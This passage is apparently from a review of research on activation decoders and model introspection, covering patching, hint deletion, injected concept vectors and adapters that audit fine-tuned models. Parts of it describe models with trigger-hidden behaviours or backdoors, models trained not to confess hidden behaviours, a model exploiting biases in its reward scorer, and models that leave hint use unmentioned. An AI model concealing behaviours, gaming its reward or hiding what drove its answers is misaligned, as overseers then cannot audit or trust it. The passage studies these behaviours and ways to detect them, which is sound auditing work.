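Transfer from features to whole activations failed badly on Qwen3-8B. Its decoder scores 70.3 for agreement on held-out features, not far behind the Llama models, but only 21.1 on whole activations, less than half of SelfIE's score. Testing only on held-out features would have missed this failure.

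Part of the problem may be the linear map that turns Llama's vectors into vectors for the other model. For Qwen, this map started from random numbers, and the decoder had to learn it from SAE features alone. With Llama-3.1-70B, Belinda Li and colleagues also tried training the map beforehand to match the two models' activations on ordinary text, which raised the score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. They report no such run for Qwen.

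SAE features may not be the best training vectors for this purpose. Pepper and colleagues tested their adapters on sentences with an unstated linking name, such as Plato in the question about *The Republic*. Adapters trained on SAE features found the name less often than adapters trained on Wikipedia topics, but more often than untrained self-patching.

#### When the label is wrong

The Neuronpedia labels score 43.3 with the simulator and the target's own decoder scores 45.1, so the decoder slightly outperforms the labels it learned from. Belinda Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had given zero for agreement. They attributed about 27% to the decoder's mistakes, 43.5% to poor labels, and the rest to errors by the judge or features that are active too rarely to characterise. One feature was active on phrases like "rather than" and "not". Its label mentioned technical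 terms about computation, and the judge rejected the decoder's description, which was about comparisons and contrasts.

Pepper and colleagues' adapter had its larger lead over its labels on Llama-3.3-70B, but that lead shrinks by about half if the labels get as many differently worded attempts as the adapter, because paraphrasing raised the labels' hit rate from 50.0% to 60.4%. Training also averages out only random errors, so the decoder will learn any error that the labelling method makes consistently.

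#### How many labels a decoder needs

Trained on only 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the training data, the target's own decoder (Llama) reached 71% of its final agreement score and 89% of its final score on whole activations. The Qwen decoder reached 35% and 46% of its final scores, which were lower. On whole activations, the Llama decoder would therefore have scored about 44 and the Qwen decoder about 10. With this little data, the Llama decoder also roughly matched the nearest-neighbour method using all the features, which is why Belinda Li and colleagues describe their method as about a hundred times more data-efficient.

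### Moving Rome into a sentence about Paris

Activation patching tests whether the target model uses an activation. For a sentence about Paris, it works like this:

1. The target model reads "Paris is the capital of", followed by a short list of permitted answers, and answers "France".
2. It reads the same text with "Rome" in place of "Paris". The researchers save the activations at "Rome" from a block of eight or nine neighbouring layers and average them into one vector v.
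3. The target model reads the Paris sentence again, but this time the researchers overwrite the activation at "Paris" with v in every layer of the block.
4. If the model now answers "Italy", the label is that the output would change to Italy. If it still answers "France", the label is that the output would remain unchanged from France.

The decoder has to predict the result from v, the Paris sentence, the layers and the token. It never receives the sentence about Rome.

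Overwriting "Paris" with v in an early layer usually changes the target model's answer. In late layers it often doesn't, probably because attention has already carried the information about Paris to later words. The vector encodes Rome in both cases, so a label describing its content would be the same, and recognising that content isn't enough to predict the result. Only the experiment shows whether the target model still depends on that position.

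The researchers can do this at any token, including those in the question and the listed answers. The sentences come from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts used to study how models store knowledge.

### Deleting a hint

The other experiment changes the input text. Belinda Li and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and added a hint such as "The answer is B". They ran the target model with and without the hint. If the model answers B with the hint and C without it, the label is that removing the hint would change the output to C.

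Models rarely mention using such hints, even when they write out their reasoning. Qwen3-8B, without any training for this task, predicted only 8.6% of the time that removing the hint would change its answer, although removing it did so on two thirds of the test questions.

The trained model in this experiment reads the question, the hint and a request to predict what would happen without the hint, but it receives no activation. It therefore isn't an activation decoder. Its results are evidence about how well a model can predict itself, which doesn't require reading vectors.

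### How well models predict the results

Belinda Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the outcomes of experiments on themselves and on each other. The table gives exact matches, which require the model to correctly predict both whether the answer changes and what it is afterwards.

| Target model and experiment | Trained on itself | Other model, trained | Itself, untrained |
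|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, activation patching | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Qwen, hint deletion | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama, activation patching | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Llama, hint deletion | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Training makes a very large difference. In all four rows, a model predicts itself better than the other model does, and the advantage ranges from 7 points for Llama to 25 for Qwen on hint deletion.

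#### The activation contributes little

The patching scores are weaker evidence that the decoder reads the vector v than they appear. For experiments on Qwen, when Belinda Li and colleagues trained Qwen as the decoder without giving it v, its exact-match score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still above the 54.1% that Llama reached with v. For experiments on Llama, Llama scored 48.6% with v and 45.2% without it, while Qwen scored 41.7% with v.

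More than half of Qwen's lead over Llama therefore does not come from reading the activation. It probably comes from the part of each label that depends on the plain sentence. To predict that the answer stays "France", a decoder must also predict that the target model answers "France" to the plain sentence. A copy of the target model can get that answer by reading the sentence, while Llama has to learn where Qwen's answers differ from its own.

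#### What balanced data leaves in

Most patches don't change the outcome, so a decoder could score well by always predicting no change. Belinda Li and colleagues therefore sampled the data so that it had similar numbers of changed and unchanged outcomes, and avoided using any one combination of token and layer too often.

Their counts for Llama show that strong patterns remained. In the test set, overwriting the last token of the subject ("Paris") in the first eight layers changed Llama's answer in 449 of 478 cases. Overwriting the listed answer that fits the other sentence ("Italy") changed Llama's answer in all 489 cases.

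A simple rule could exploit this by predicting whichever outcome was more common in the training data for each combination of token kind and layer block. Based on the published counts, the rule would be right in 4,598 of 5,600 test cases, or 82%. Its macro-F1 for changed against unchanged would also be about 0.82, compared with 0.775 for the trained Llama decoder.

The rule can't produce the new answer, so the decoder's exact-match score shows that it learned more than the rule. But a decoder could learn from these general patterns when an intervention matters, without examining the vector or the sentence. Leaving the layer and token out of the prompt wouldn't prevent this, because a model that Belinda Li and colleagues trained to identify them from the vector and the text succeeded 98.7% of the time.

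For hint deletion they varied the wording of the hint instead, giving Llama a weaker hint about the answer to a previous, unrelated question. Even so, deleting the hint changes the answer on 67% of the test questions for Qwen, compared with 37% for Llama. A model that learned only to say "changed" for Qwen would get the first half of the label right about two-thirds of the time, but it would still have to produce the answer Qwen gives without the hint.

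### One question per model

Because these labels come from experiments on the target model, they are true of it in a way that a guess about a pirate's goals is not. They are also very uniform. Every patching label fits one of two sentence templates, and so does every hint label. Belinda Li and colleagues train a separate model for each type of question, and they do not test in their paper whether a model trained on one type can answer another. Nobody knows, for example, whether learning to describe features helps a decoder predict the result of a patch.

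*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, also leaves this open. It uses hint deletion and similar experiments on moral judgements and refusals, but trains and tests each model on a single task.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing transfer. In its pipeline, an AI agent finds odd behaviour in a model's ordinary conversations, edits the prompt in several ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program, getting the range of a random number wrong in 26 of 30 replies when the program's two parameters were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

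Each experiment yields a claim that a given edit would change the behaviour. The claim is labelled true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed the rate by at most 15. The false claims are plausible because the agent thought each edit was promising enough to try.

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such claims about its own conversations, then asked it whether hints had affected its answers, which the training had not targeted. Before training, it said in nearly every case that the hint had mattered. After training, when the hint was a user's own view of a moral dilemma, it said the view had mattered in 82% of the cases where the view had changed its answer and in 9% of those where it hadn't. On MMLU questions the figures were 83% and 53%, so it still often said a hint had mattered when it hadn't.

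A model trained on varied experiments can therefore apply some of what it learns to a new setting. But the training and test questions are both about edits to a prompt, and the model receives no activations in either case. Two existing decoders that do read activations, an Activation Oracle and an NLA, didn't help Claude Opus 4.8 judge claims that a detail in the prompt caused Gemma's behaviour. The NLA's descriptions often mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but they stated that the detail caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the true claims.

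### Privileged access or similar activations?

Belinda Li and colleagues interpret their results as support for what they call the privileged access hypothesis, that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. This is weaker than the claim that a decoder provides privileged information, because a model can explain itself more accurately than other models can even if its explanations could all have been inferred from the input text. Barez and colleagues give a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which the model has access to internal variables that outside observers can't reliably recover from its behaviour.

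A simpler explanation of the advantage for feature descriptions is that a decoder may do well whenever its own activations resemble the target's, because it can then read the vectors without first learning a translation. The comparisons fit this explanation closely. Llama-3-8B's activations are 97% similar to those of the target, Llama-3.1-8B, and it describes the target's features just as well as the target does. Qwen's activations are about 0.1% similar. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, its instruction-tuned sibling got an agreement score of 57.1, while Gemma-2-9B itself got only 43.5.

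Belinda Li and colleagues themselves report this link with similarity and treat it as the reason privileged access exists. The disagreement is about what the link implies. If the advantage is only a matter of translation, another model should do as well once it has a good enough translator.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes an adapter with about 240 million parameters that converts one model's activations into vectors another model can read. The adapter first learns to reconstruct input texts from activations, and then the adapter and decoder both train on questions. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a decoder built from Llama scored 0.379 on BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to the correct one. Decoders built from the smaller Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-14B scored 0.369 and 0.388.

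A decoder built from a different model can therefore match a copy of the target model, at least on these questions, which are about the input text. But it needed 469,000 texts for reconstruction and 950,000 question-answer pairs. This suggests that the main benefit of decoding with a copy of the target model is needing far fewer labels, which agrees with the data-efficiency result.

#### Predicting yourself without reading vectors

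Similar activations can't fully explain the copy's advantage in hint deletion, where nobody injects an activation. The missing part of the label is the target's answer to the question without the hint, and a copy of the target can produce that answer by working through the question. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes this point about an earlier experiment by Binder and colleagues, arguing that a model may predict its own behaviour best just by simulating its own processing, which requires no ability to observe its internal states.

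Singh and colleagues also show why a label computed from activations can be misleading. In an earlier study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from its internal states. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict these labels from the input's word embeddings at least as well as Llama did.

The evidence for a general self-advantage is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help others predict that behaviour better than explanations from models of other families, even stronger models. But Barez and colleagues cite a study in which models estimated their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their word choices are) no better than they estimated that of other models. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*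 (2026) concludes from several such comparisons that accurate explanations of behaviour may not require activations.

Karvonen and colleagues pose the most direct challenge, using the same pair of models as Belinda Li and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 23,944 claims about one of the two models, then did the same with claims about the other. In both cases, the model learning about the other predicted the results of new experiments as well as the model learning about itself.

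Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why their result differs. The self-advantage may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues also found no self-advantage with hints, using another pair of models. Or it may take more data to appear when the experiments are varied, because a model must first learn the target's general habits. Karvonen and colleagues' setup also differed in that the models saw the target's own reply and only had to answer yes or no. A copy of the target has less to gain from simulating itself when it doesn't have to supply the target's alternative answer.

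#### Which model does the explanation describe?

Fine-tuning a copy of the target model to explain itself also changes the copy's behaviour. Guo and colleagues computed hint-deletion labels from the original Qwen3-8B and trained a copy on them, with a penalty to keep the copy's ordinary answers close to the original's. The copy's behaviour still drifted a little. After training, its explanations matched its own behaviour 88% of the time and the original's behaviour 78.5% of the time. Where the two models behaved differently, the explanations matched the copy's behaviour in 79% of cases.

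This happened even when all the labels came from Llama, whose labels agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time. Accuracy then fell to 69%. Guo and colleagues also patched activations in the trained copy and found that mostly the same positions affected its answers and its explanations, with a correlation of 0.89. Without the penalty, the correlation was 0.53, and the explanations fitted the original model better than they fitted the copy.

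These models have therefore learned more than a list of labels, and seem to reuse the process that produces their answers. This helps developers who want a model to report on itself, but it causes errors for an auditor who wants to know about the original model. Wherever the copy has drifted from the original, its explanation will usually describe the copy.

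## Labels from properties deliberately put into a model

With patching, researchers have to run the experiment and record the outcome before they have a label. They can also know the label in advance by putting the property into the model themselves, either by adding a vector for a known concept to the model's activations or by fine-tuning the model until it has a known behaviour.

In most of this work, the altered model answers questions about itself without a separate decoder, so information about the change has to reach the answer through the model's own later layers.

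### Adding "bread" to the activations

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made concept vectors from the prompt "Tell me about bread" and the same prompt with other words. He saved the activation just before the reply begins and subtracted the average for the other words:

v(bread) = h(bread) − average h(other words)

The subtraction removes whatever all these prompts share, such as the request for a description. If h(bread) is (5, 3) and the average is (4, 1), then v is (1, 2). Injecting v at strength α adds αv to the activations at the same layer. With α = 2, an activation of (3, 0) becomes (5, 4).

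Pepper and colleagues made their Wikipedia vectors in much the same way, but put each one in a prompt with a question about its meaning. Lindsey instead injected the vector while the model was answering a question about whether anyone had injected a thought and, if so, what it was about.

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected concept before mentioning what it was, and named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model could otherwise notice an odd word in its own reply and infer that the concept had been injected. Claude Opus 4.1, which had no training for this task, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. Without an injection, the production Claude models never reported one in 100 trials.

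In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the vector for "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. The vector had affected the model's wording but not its answer about detection. At higher injection strengths, the model often stopped answering the question and wrote about the concept instead.

When a model correctly says that a thought has been injected and names the concept, the name is the less surprising part. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) points out that adding a "bread" direction in a late layer makes the model more likely to output "bread" anyway. But that direction has no obvious connection to the claim that someone has injected a thought, so a correct "yes" is better evidence that the model has registered something about its own state, provided the injection doesn't simply make it answer yes to every question.

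### When the injection itself produces a "yes"

Lindsey checked whether injection simply makes the model more likely to say yes by injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. Smaller models can fail this check completely. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it detected an injected thought, and also whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, injection pushed both answers towards "yes" by nearly the same amount, with a correlation of 0.999, so a "yes" from this model was not evidence that it had detected the injected thought.

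They therefore switched to a question that can't be answered with yes or no. The researchers give the model ten numbered sentences and inject a vector into the tokens of one of them. The model has to say which one. They repeat the trial with the injection in each position, so a preference for a particular number doesn't help.

Training on this task raised Llama-1B's accuracy from 9.6% to 60.6%, where chance is 10%. The 3B and 8B models reached only 34.7% and 28.3%. These figures average over all tested layers and strengths, and every model trained on concept vectors reached 100% at its best setting. Llama-1B trained on random vectors instead reached only 14.9%.

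Hahami and colleagues also report transfer to a task that was not in the training data, deciding which of two sentences received the stronger injection. Training raised Llama-1B's average accuracy from 30.2% to 52.2%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing, although the trained model was always right at its best setting.

### Training on injections, noise and clean inputs

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) kept the yes/no question and controlled false alarms through the training data. They used 500 concepts and injected each concept's vector at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the network. In half of the detection examples, the model had to name the injected concept. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. One eighth contained random noise of the same length as a concept vector, and one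 eighth contained no injection.

The table shows results on 121 concepts that were not in the training data. The naming column gives the share of injections in which the model named the right concept.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Naming after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
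| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models raised a false alarm in the evaluation's 125 clean trials, a result compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4%. In a separate test of where to inject the vector, Gemma 2 9B had a false-positive rate of 4% to 6%.

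The noise examples are a stricter control because noise also disturbs the model. Gemma correctly rejected 94% of them, so it wasn't answering yes to just any disturbance. But these examples also change what the label means, because the correct answer is no even though the researchers changed the activations. The model therefore learned to recognise vectors that resemble concept vectors, which is a narrower task than detecting any change to its activations.

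#### Which vectors set it off

Gemma's ability to detect concept vectors proved narrow when Rivera and Africa tested it on vectors made by other methods. They compared these with the training vectors using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Vectors from logistic regression had a similarity of 0.86, and Gemma detected 91% of them. Vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most, had a similarity of 0.29, and Gemma detected 1% of them.

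Training may have caused part of this failure. It taught the model to ignore random directions, and a vector with a similarity of 0.29 may look more like noise than like a concept. A low false-alarm rate on noise doesn't mean the model will detect an unfamiliar kind of injection.

Strength matters just as much. Rivera and Africa derive a signal-to-noise ratio for an ideal detector. In the simplest case, where activations vary along v independently of other directions, it comes to

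signal-to-noise ratio = α × ‖v‖ / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of ordinary activations along v. If v has length 3 and σ is 2, an injection at α = 0.5 shifts the activation by 0.75 standard deviations, which is well within the normal range. At α = 2 the shift is 3 standard deviations, which rarely happens by chance. Gemma's detection rate rose from 0% at α = 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2, as one would expect if the injection has to stand out from normal variation.

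#### The price of detection

Training damaged some of the models. Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Reducing the size of the trained weight change by 10% kept detection intact but raised the score to only 33.2%. Even without an injection, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, up from 1%.

Detecting an injection didn't help the models resist it either. On factual questions, vectors that push towards a wrong answer worked 4 to 25 percentage points more often after training in all five models that Rivera and Africa tested. Training a model to report on itself this way therefore noticeably changes the model being audited.

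### Does training add an ability or bring one out?

Much less training can have a similar effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* trained only one vector, which was added to the output of an MLP in Gemma 3 27B on every input. The training used 400 concepts. When a concept was injected, the target response was "Yes, I detect an injected thought" followed by the word for the concept. Otherwise, the target was a denial. On 100 held-out concepts, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points, and the share of injections that the model both detected and named rose by 54.7 points. There were no false positives.

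A constant vector contains no information about the injected concept, so the model must already have been able to carry most of that information to its answer. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect without training. Giving a Qwen-32B model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

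Experiments on Gemma's internal features suggest why the ability is usually hidden. Some features in later layers, which *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* calls gates, push the answer towards "No" by default. An injected vector activates many weak features in the layers just after the injection, and these suppress the gates. Restoring the strongest gates to their normal activity during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%, but reduced correct naming of the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection and naming therefore depend on largely different parts of the network.

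This separation matters for anyone who uses the label "bread". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues from tests on two very large open models that a model can notice that something is unusual without reliably identifying what it is. Singh and colleagues question whether a model that detects something unusual represents its own state or is only sensitive to irregularity, which it then reports. They also warn that fine-tuning could install a mechanism that works only for this task. The single-vector result makes a newly installed mechanism less likely, but it doesn't settle whether the model represents its own state.

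A separate decoder avoids the detection problem because it is given the altered activations and only has to describe what they contain. Huang and colleagues steered the activations of a user message towards a concept and asked their decoder whether the assistant was thinking about anything specific. It named the concepts better than either a LatentQA decoder or the target model when asked directly. For a researcher who only wants to know what a vector contains, self-report seems harder than using a decoder.

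### Fine-tuning copies to have known behaviours

A behaviour can be planted in the weights instead. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter to describe what fine-tuning had changed:

1. They choose a label, such as the topic "NBA", and have a language model write replies that refer to it.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the original model on these replies, which adds a change Δ to its weights W.
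3. They repeat this for thousands of topics, giving each copy its own Δ.
4. They train one LoRA adapter A, which they attach to each copy in turn. With the weights W + Δ + A, the model has to answer "What topic were you trained on?" with the right label.

The question is always the same and only Δ differs between the copies, so text inversion doesn't help.

Goel and colleagues made the task harder by hiding each topic behind a trigger. For example, one copy mentioned the NBA only if the user's message began with a code starting with 432. They trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others, all with different topics. On a scale from 1 to 5, the adapter scored 4.76 for Qwen3-4B, while asking the same copies without it scored 1.21. The question didn't include the trigger, so the adapter revealed topics that the copies would not normally have mentioned.

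In a second experiment, each copy was fine-tuned on 100 news stories about the same invented event, and a new adapter had to give the headline. The adapter for Qwen3-4B scored 4.22, so the method also works when the answer is a sentence that never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

#### Where the method stops working

Neither adapter worked on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines, and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, even though another language model converted their answers into the right format. Both scores are close to those of the copies without an adapter. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small size and narrow range of the training data.

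They also trained an adapter to report the trigger code instead of the topic, and it failed on all 100 test copies for each of five models. They suggest that the trigger is harder to report. The model can report the topic by producing something it already tends to produce, but to report the trigger it would have to work out which input activates a behaviour, which is like recovering a password from a program that only checks it.

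It isn't clear what information such an adapter uses, and Goel and colleagues leave the question open. The model doesn't receive Δ as an input, so Δ can affect the answer only by changing the activations the model computes while processing the question. The adapter may have learned to interpret those activations, which would make it another form of activation decoder.

### Training across more kinds of behaviour

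In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed the suggestion to diversify. They trained their main adapter on about 600 fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.3-70B in six categories. Some copies had harmless quirks, such as bringing up tidal pools in any context. Others played harmful roles, followed a fixed rule in their choices, or misbehaved only in certain situations, for example by adding errors when asked to fix spelling. After ordinary fine-tuning of the adapter, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues used DPO to train it to give accurate reports rather than plausible inventions.

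The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. An AI agent investigated each model with one auditing tool and made ten guesses. The agent found the behaviour in 59% of runs with the adapter, 53% with the next best tool, and 44% with the best tool that examines a model's internals, a group that includes Activation Oracles. The margin over the next best tool is modest, but the adapter had never been trained on models like these.

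Two further tests were less similar to the adapter's training data. In the first, nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. Another model summarised the adapter's reports into five guesses, which revealed the missing refusals in 57.8% of runs but never mentioned the cipher. The second test used a model trained to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its answers. The adapter revealed 16 of them, compared with 2 without it, but never stated the goal that connected them.

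#### How much variety helps

Shenoy and colleagues varied the number of training categories with Qwen3-14B. Increasing it from one to seven raised the share of correct reports on held-out behaviours of the trained kinds from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the share rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. More variety therefore helped much less with unfamiliar models, at least at this size.

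The choice of categories also affects what the adapter tends to report. Adding the copies that play harmless expert roles to the training data lowered the average share of correct reports on some of the AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report a harmful behaviour.

The adapter also has a high false-positive rate. On a model without a planted behaviour, it often describes one from its training data. This may be partly because every copy used in training had a planted behaviour. Rivera and Africa's clean examples taught their models to answer no, and similar examples could teach an adapter to report that it found nothing. Until then, an auditor has to check each report against the model's behaviour.

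### Explanations that follow a changing model

An adapter is useful only if its description changes with the model it is attached to. In the hint-deletion experiments by Guo and colleagues, explanations tracked the trained model's current behaviour even though the labels stayed fixed. They found the same with moral judgements and refusals. Where a model's new behaviour differed from the labels, its explanations matched the new behaviour in 82% of cases for moral judgements and 63% for refusals.

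In one experiment, Guo and colleagues planted behaviour that the labels couldn't have covered. They trained Qwen3-8B on nonsense questions in the same format as the hint questions. The model learned to answer them with and without the hint, but received no explanations for them. It then correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint for 90.5% of these questions, and for 79.8% of new nonsense questions. A model trained on the same explanations but not on the nonsense questions predicted this behaviour only at chance.

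The effect also persisted across four mixtures with more ordinary training data, including empathetic conversations that make a model more sycophantic. A developer might therefore not need to compute new labels each time training changes a model.

It is less clear what causes the effect. Guo and colleagues constructed label sets in which a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour. The explanations followed the behaviour when at least 70% of the labels matched, and became inaccurate at 60% or below. But the effect also appeared with Llama's labels, which matched the original Qwen's only about half the time. This may be because the wrong labels in the constructed sets were random, while Llama's followed a pattern. Changing the learning rate also gave results that agreement between labels and behaviour doesn't explain.

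### Are planted properties like natural ones?

When researchers plant a property in a model, they know why the altered model differs from the original. But auditors usually look for properties that nobody planted, and several results suggest that these are harder to report.

This kind of detector works only if the injected vector stands out from the normal variation in activations along v, which is σ in the signal-to-noise formula. A concept that the model represents in its ordinary work is part of that variation, so it produces no unusual shift to detect. Lindsey also cautions that injection puts a model in a situation it never meets in training or normal use, and that it is unclear how the results carry over.

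Fine-tuning can also leave unusually clear traces. Shenoy and colleagues tried to limit this by mixing ordinary conversations into the training data and removing replies that explicitly mentioned the behaviour. They also tested whether an adapter can report a behaviour that was already present in its starting model. The adapter reported the two behaviours tested in 22% and 26% of replies when fine-tuning added them after adapter training, but in only 8% and 10% when they were there from the start. Even in the starting model, researchers had planted the behaviours through an earlier round of fine-tuning. On the unmodified Llama, many of the behaviours the adapter reported were made-up ones from its training set.

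*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses planting to correct a weakness of natural labels. A model that learns to report one of its internal signals may instead predict the value from other features correlated with it. The researchers therefore replace the signal with a random value during training and use that value as the label, so only a model that reads the signal can give the right answer. If the natural values run from −1 to 1, they might draw from −3 to 3, because a wider range makes the signal harder to ignore. The results also suggest that models can't report some of their signals in natural form but can after some changes.

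#### What the label leaves out

A label that names what someone added can also omit part of what the model now represents. A vector made from the word "bread" contains everything that distinguishes that prompt from the others. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the average difference between concept vectors that Gemma detected and those it missed pointed towards words like "facts" and "knowledge" and away from "confused" and "ambiguous". The vectors evidently carried something like confidence as well as the topic given in the label.

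Fine-tuning can fail to produce the behaviour in the label. Shenoy and colleagues found that some copies that were meant to show a behaviour on rare occasions did not show it at all in testing. They kept these copies because leaving them out made no clear difference to the adapter, but the labels for those copies describe the intended behaviour rather than the observed one.

Information planted in a text may not reach the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) generated stories and marketplace listings from templates, so the correct value of every detail was known. Probes recovered some details from the activations with 55% to 72% accuracy, but a decoder stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time, so it was missing information that the activations contained. Other details had faded from the activation or had not yet appeared in the text at that position, so the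 decoder could only have guessed them.

Dingeto also trained the small model Pythia-160M so that chosen words stayed easy to recover from its activations. A new probe detected these words almost perfectly, but a new decoder output them correctly only 44% to 46% of the time. As with the invented facts in PersonaQA, a planted label needs a separate check, such as a probe, to show whether an error arises because the decoder failed or because the activation lacked the information.

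## Training targets that need no question-answer labels

Most of the labels described so far required someone to write an answer, run an experiment or alter a model. The text around the position an activation came from, and the activation itself, can also serve as targets without any of that work. The number of training examples is then limited only by the amount of text to process.

### Predicting the neighbouring text

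In context prediction, the decoder receives activations from part of a text and has to produce the words just before or after that part. Suppose the target model processes "The committee met on Tuesday to vote on the new budget". The researcher saves the activations at "to vote on" and gives them to the decoder, which has to produce either the preceding words, "committee met on Tuesday", or the following words, "the new budget".

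Karvonen and colleagues train their Activation Oracles by giving the decoder activations from K neighbouring tokens and asking for the previous or next J tokens. They draw K and J at random from 1 to 20, though their appendix gives the range as 1 to 50. The two sets of tokens never overlap, so the decoder can't simply copy the answer. Half of the text comes from web pages and half from chatbot conversations.

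These labels are free of annotation errors because each one is a piece of the text. But when the target is earlier text, doing the task perfectly means recovering the exact words the target model received, which is text inversion. The decoder gets no extra reward for reading what the model computed from those words. It can also keep reproducing the text after later training on questions. On one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that decoders that had been trained on two or three million examples of this kind ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding text.

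Predicting later text is different because the target model processes text from left to right. When it computes the activation at "vote on", it has not yet processed "the new budget", so the only information the activation can contain about the later text is the model's predictions of it. A decoder that reads those predictions will predict the later text better than one that guesses without them.

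However, the decoder can also recover "met on Tuesday to vote on" and continue the sentence itself, as any language model can. Bauer and colleagues raise this objection to training on web pages, where predicting the next words mainly requires knowing the earlier ones. Because a person wrote the page, the label can also contradict what the activation encodes. The label is "the new budget" even if the target model predicted that the committee would vote on a merger. Training on text the target model generated avoids this mismatch, but switching to it improved the AObench score only slightly.

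### Forcing the prediction through a few concepts

Huang and colleagues also train on predicting later text, but they use an encoder to restrict the information that reaches the decoder. They cut web text into three consecutive stretches of 16 tokens each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processes the first two, and the encoder receives its layer 15 activations from the middle stretch. The decoder learns to predict the third stretch from the encoder's output. They call the whole system a predictive concept decoder.

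The encoder has a list of 32,768 concepts, each of which is a direction in activation space. For an activation a, it computes

a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁ · a + b)

W₁ and b give every concept a score, TopK sets all but the 16 highest scores to zero, and W₂ turns the remaining scores back into a vector for the decoder. If there were four concepts and TopK kept two, scores of 0.2, 3.1, −0.5 and 1.4 would become 0, 3.1, 0 and 1.4. The encoder and decoder train together. Afterwards, an automated procedure describes each concept from the texts in which it is active.

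The encoder never receives a question, so it has to select concepts that are useful for many purposes. A user who doubts the decoder's answer can look up the few concepts it was based on.

This restriction doesn't prevent text inversion. There are about 2¹⁹⁶ ways to choose 16 concepts from 32,768, and specifying one token of Llama's vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so the concepts for a single activation could in principle encode 11 tokens. Many of the descriptions also refer to specific words, such as "denim". The restriction makes the information visible, but most of it can still be about the text.

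#### How good the concepts are

Nearly a third of the concepts became inactive during a training run on 72 million tokens. Huang and colleagues kept over 90% active by adding a loss term that pushes inactive concepts towards the activations they most resemble.

Huang and colleagues measured a concept's quality by how well a simulator could predict its activity from its description. Quality rose with more training text but began to level off at around 100 million tokens. By then, SAEs with 50 active components, trained on the same text, scored higher. These SAEs learned by rebuilding the activation. When Huang and colleagues instead trained SAEs to preserve the target model's output predictions, quality levelled off too. They suggest that predicting text may be too easy, so it stops providing a useful training signal sooner than rebuilding the activation does.

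#### From predicting text to answering questions

The researchers then froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder on SynthSys, the questions about what a model assumes about its user. On gender and age, two attributes held out from training, the system matched a LatentQA decoder that received the whole activation, but only if it had first trained on at least 36 million tokens of text prediction. A version with a ready-made SAE as its encoder did poorly, so the concepts have to be learned together with the decoder.

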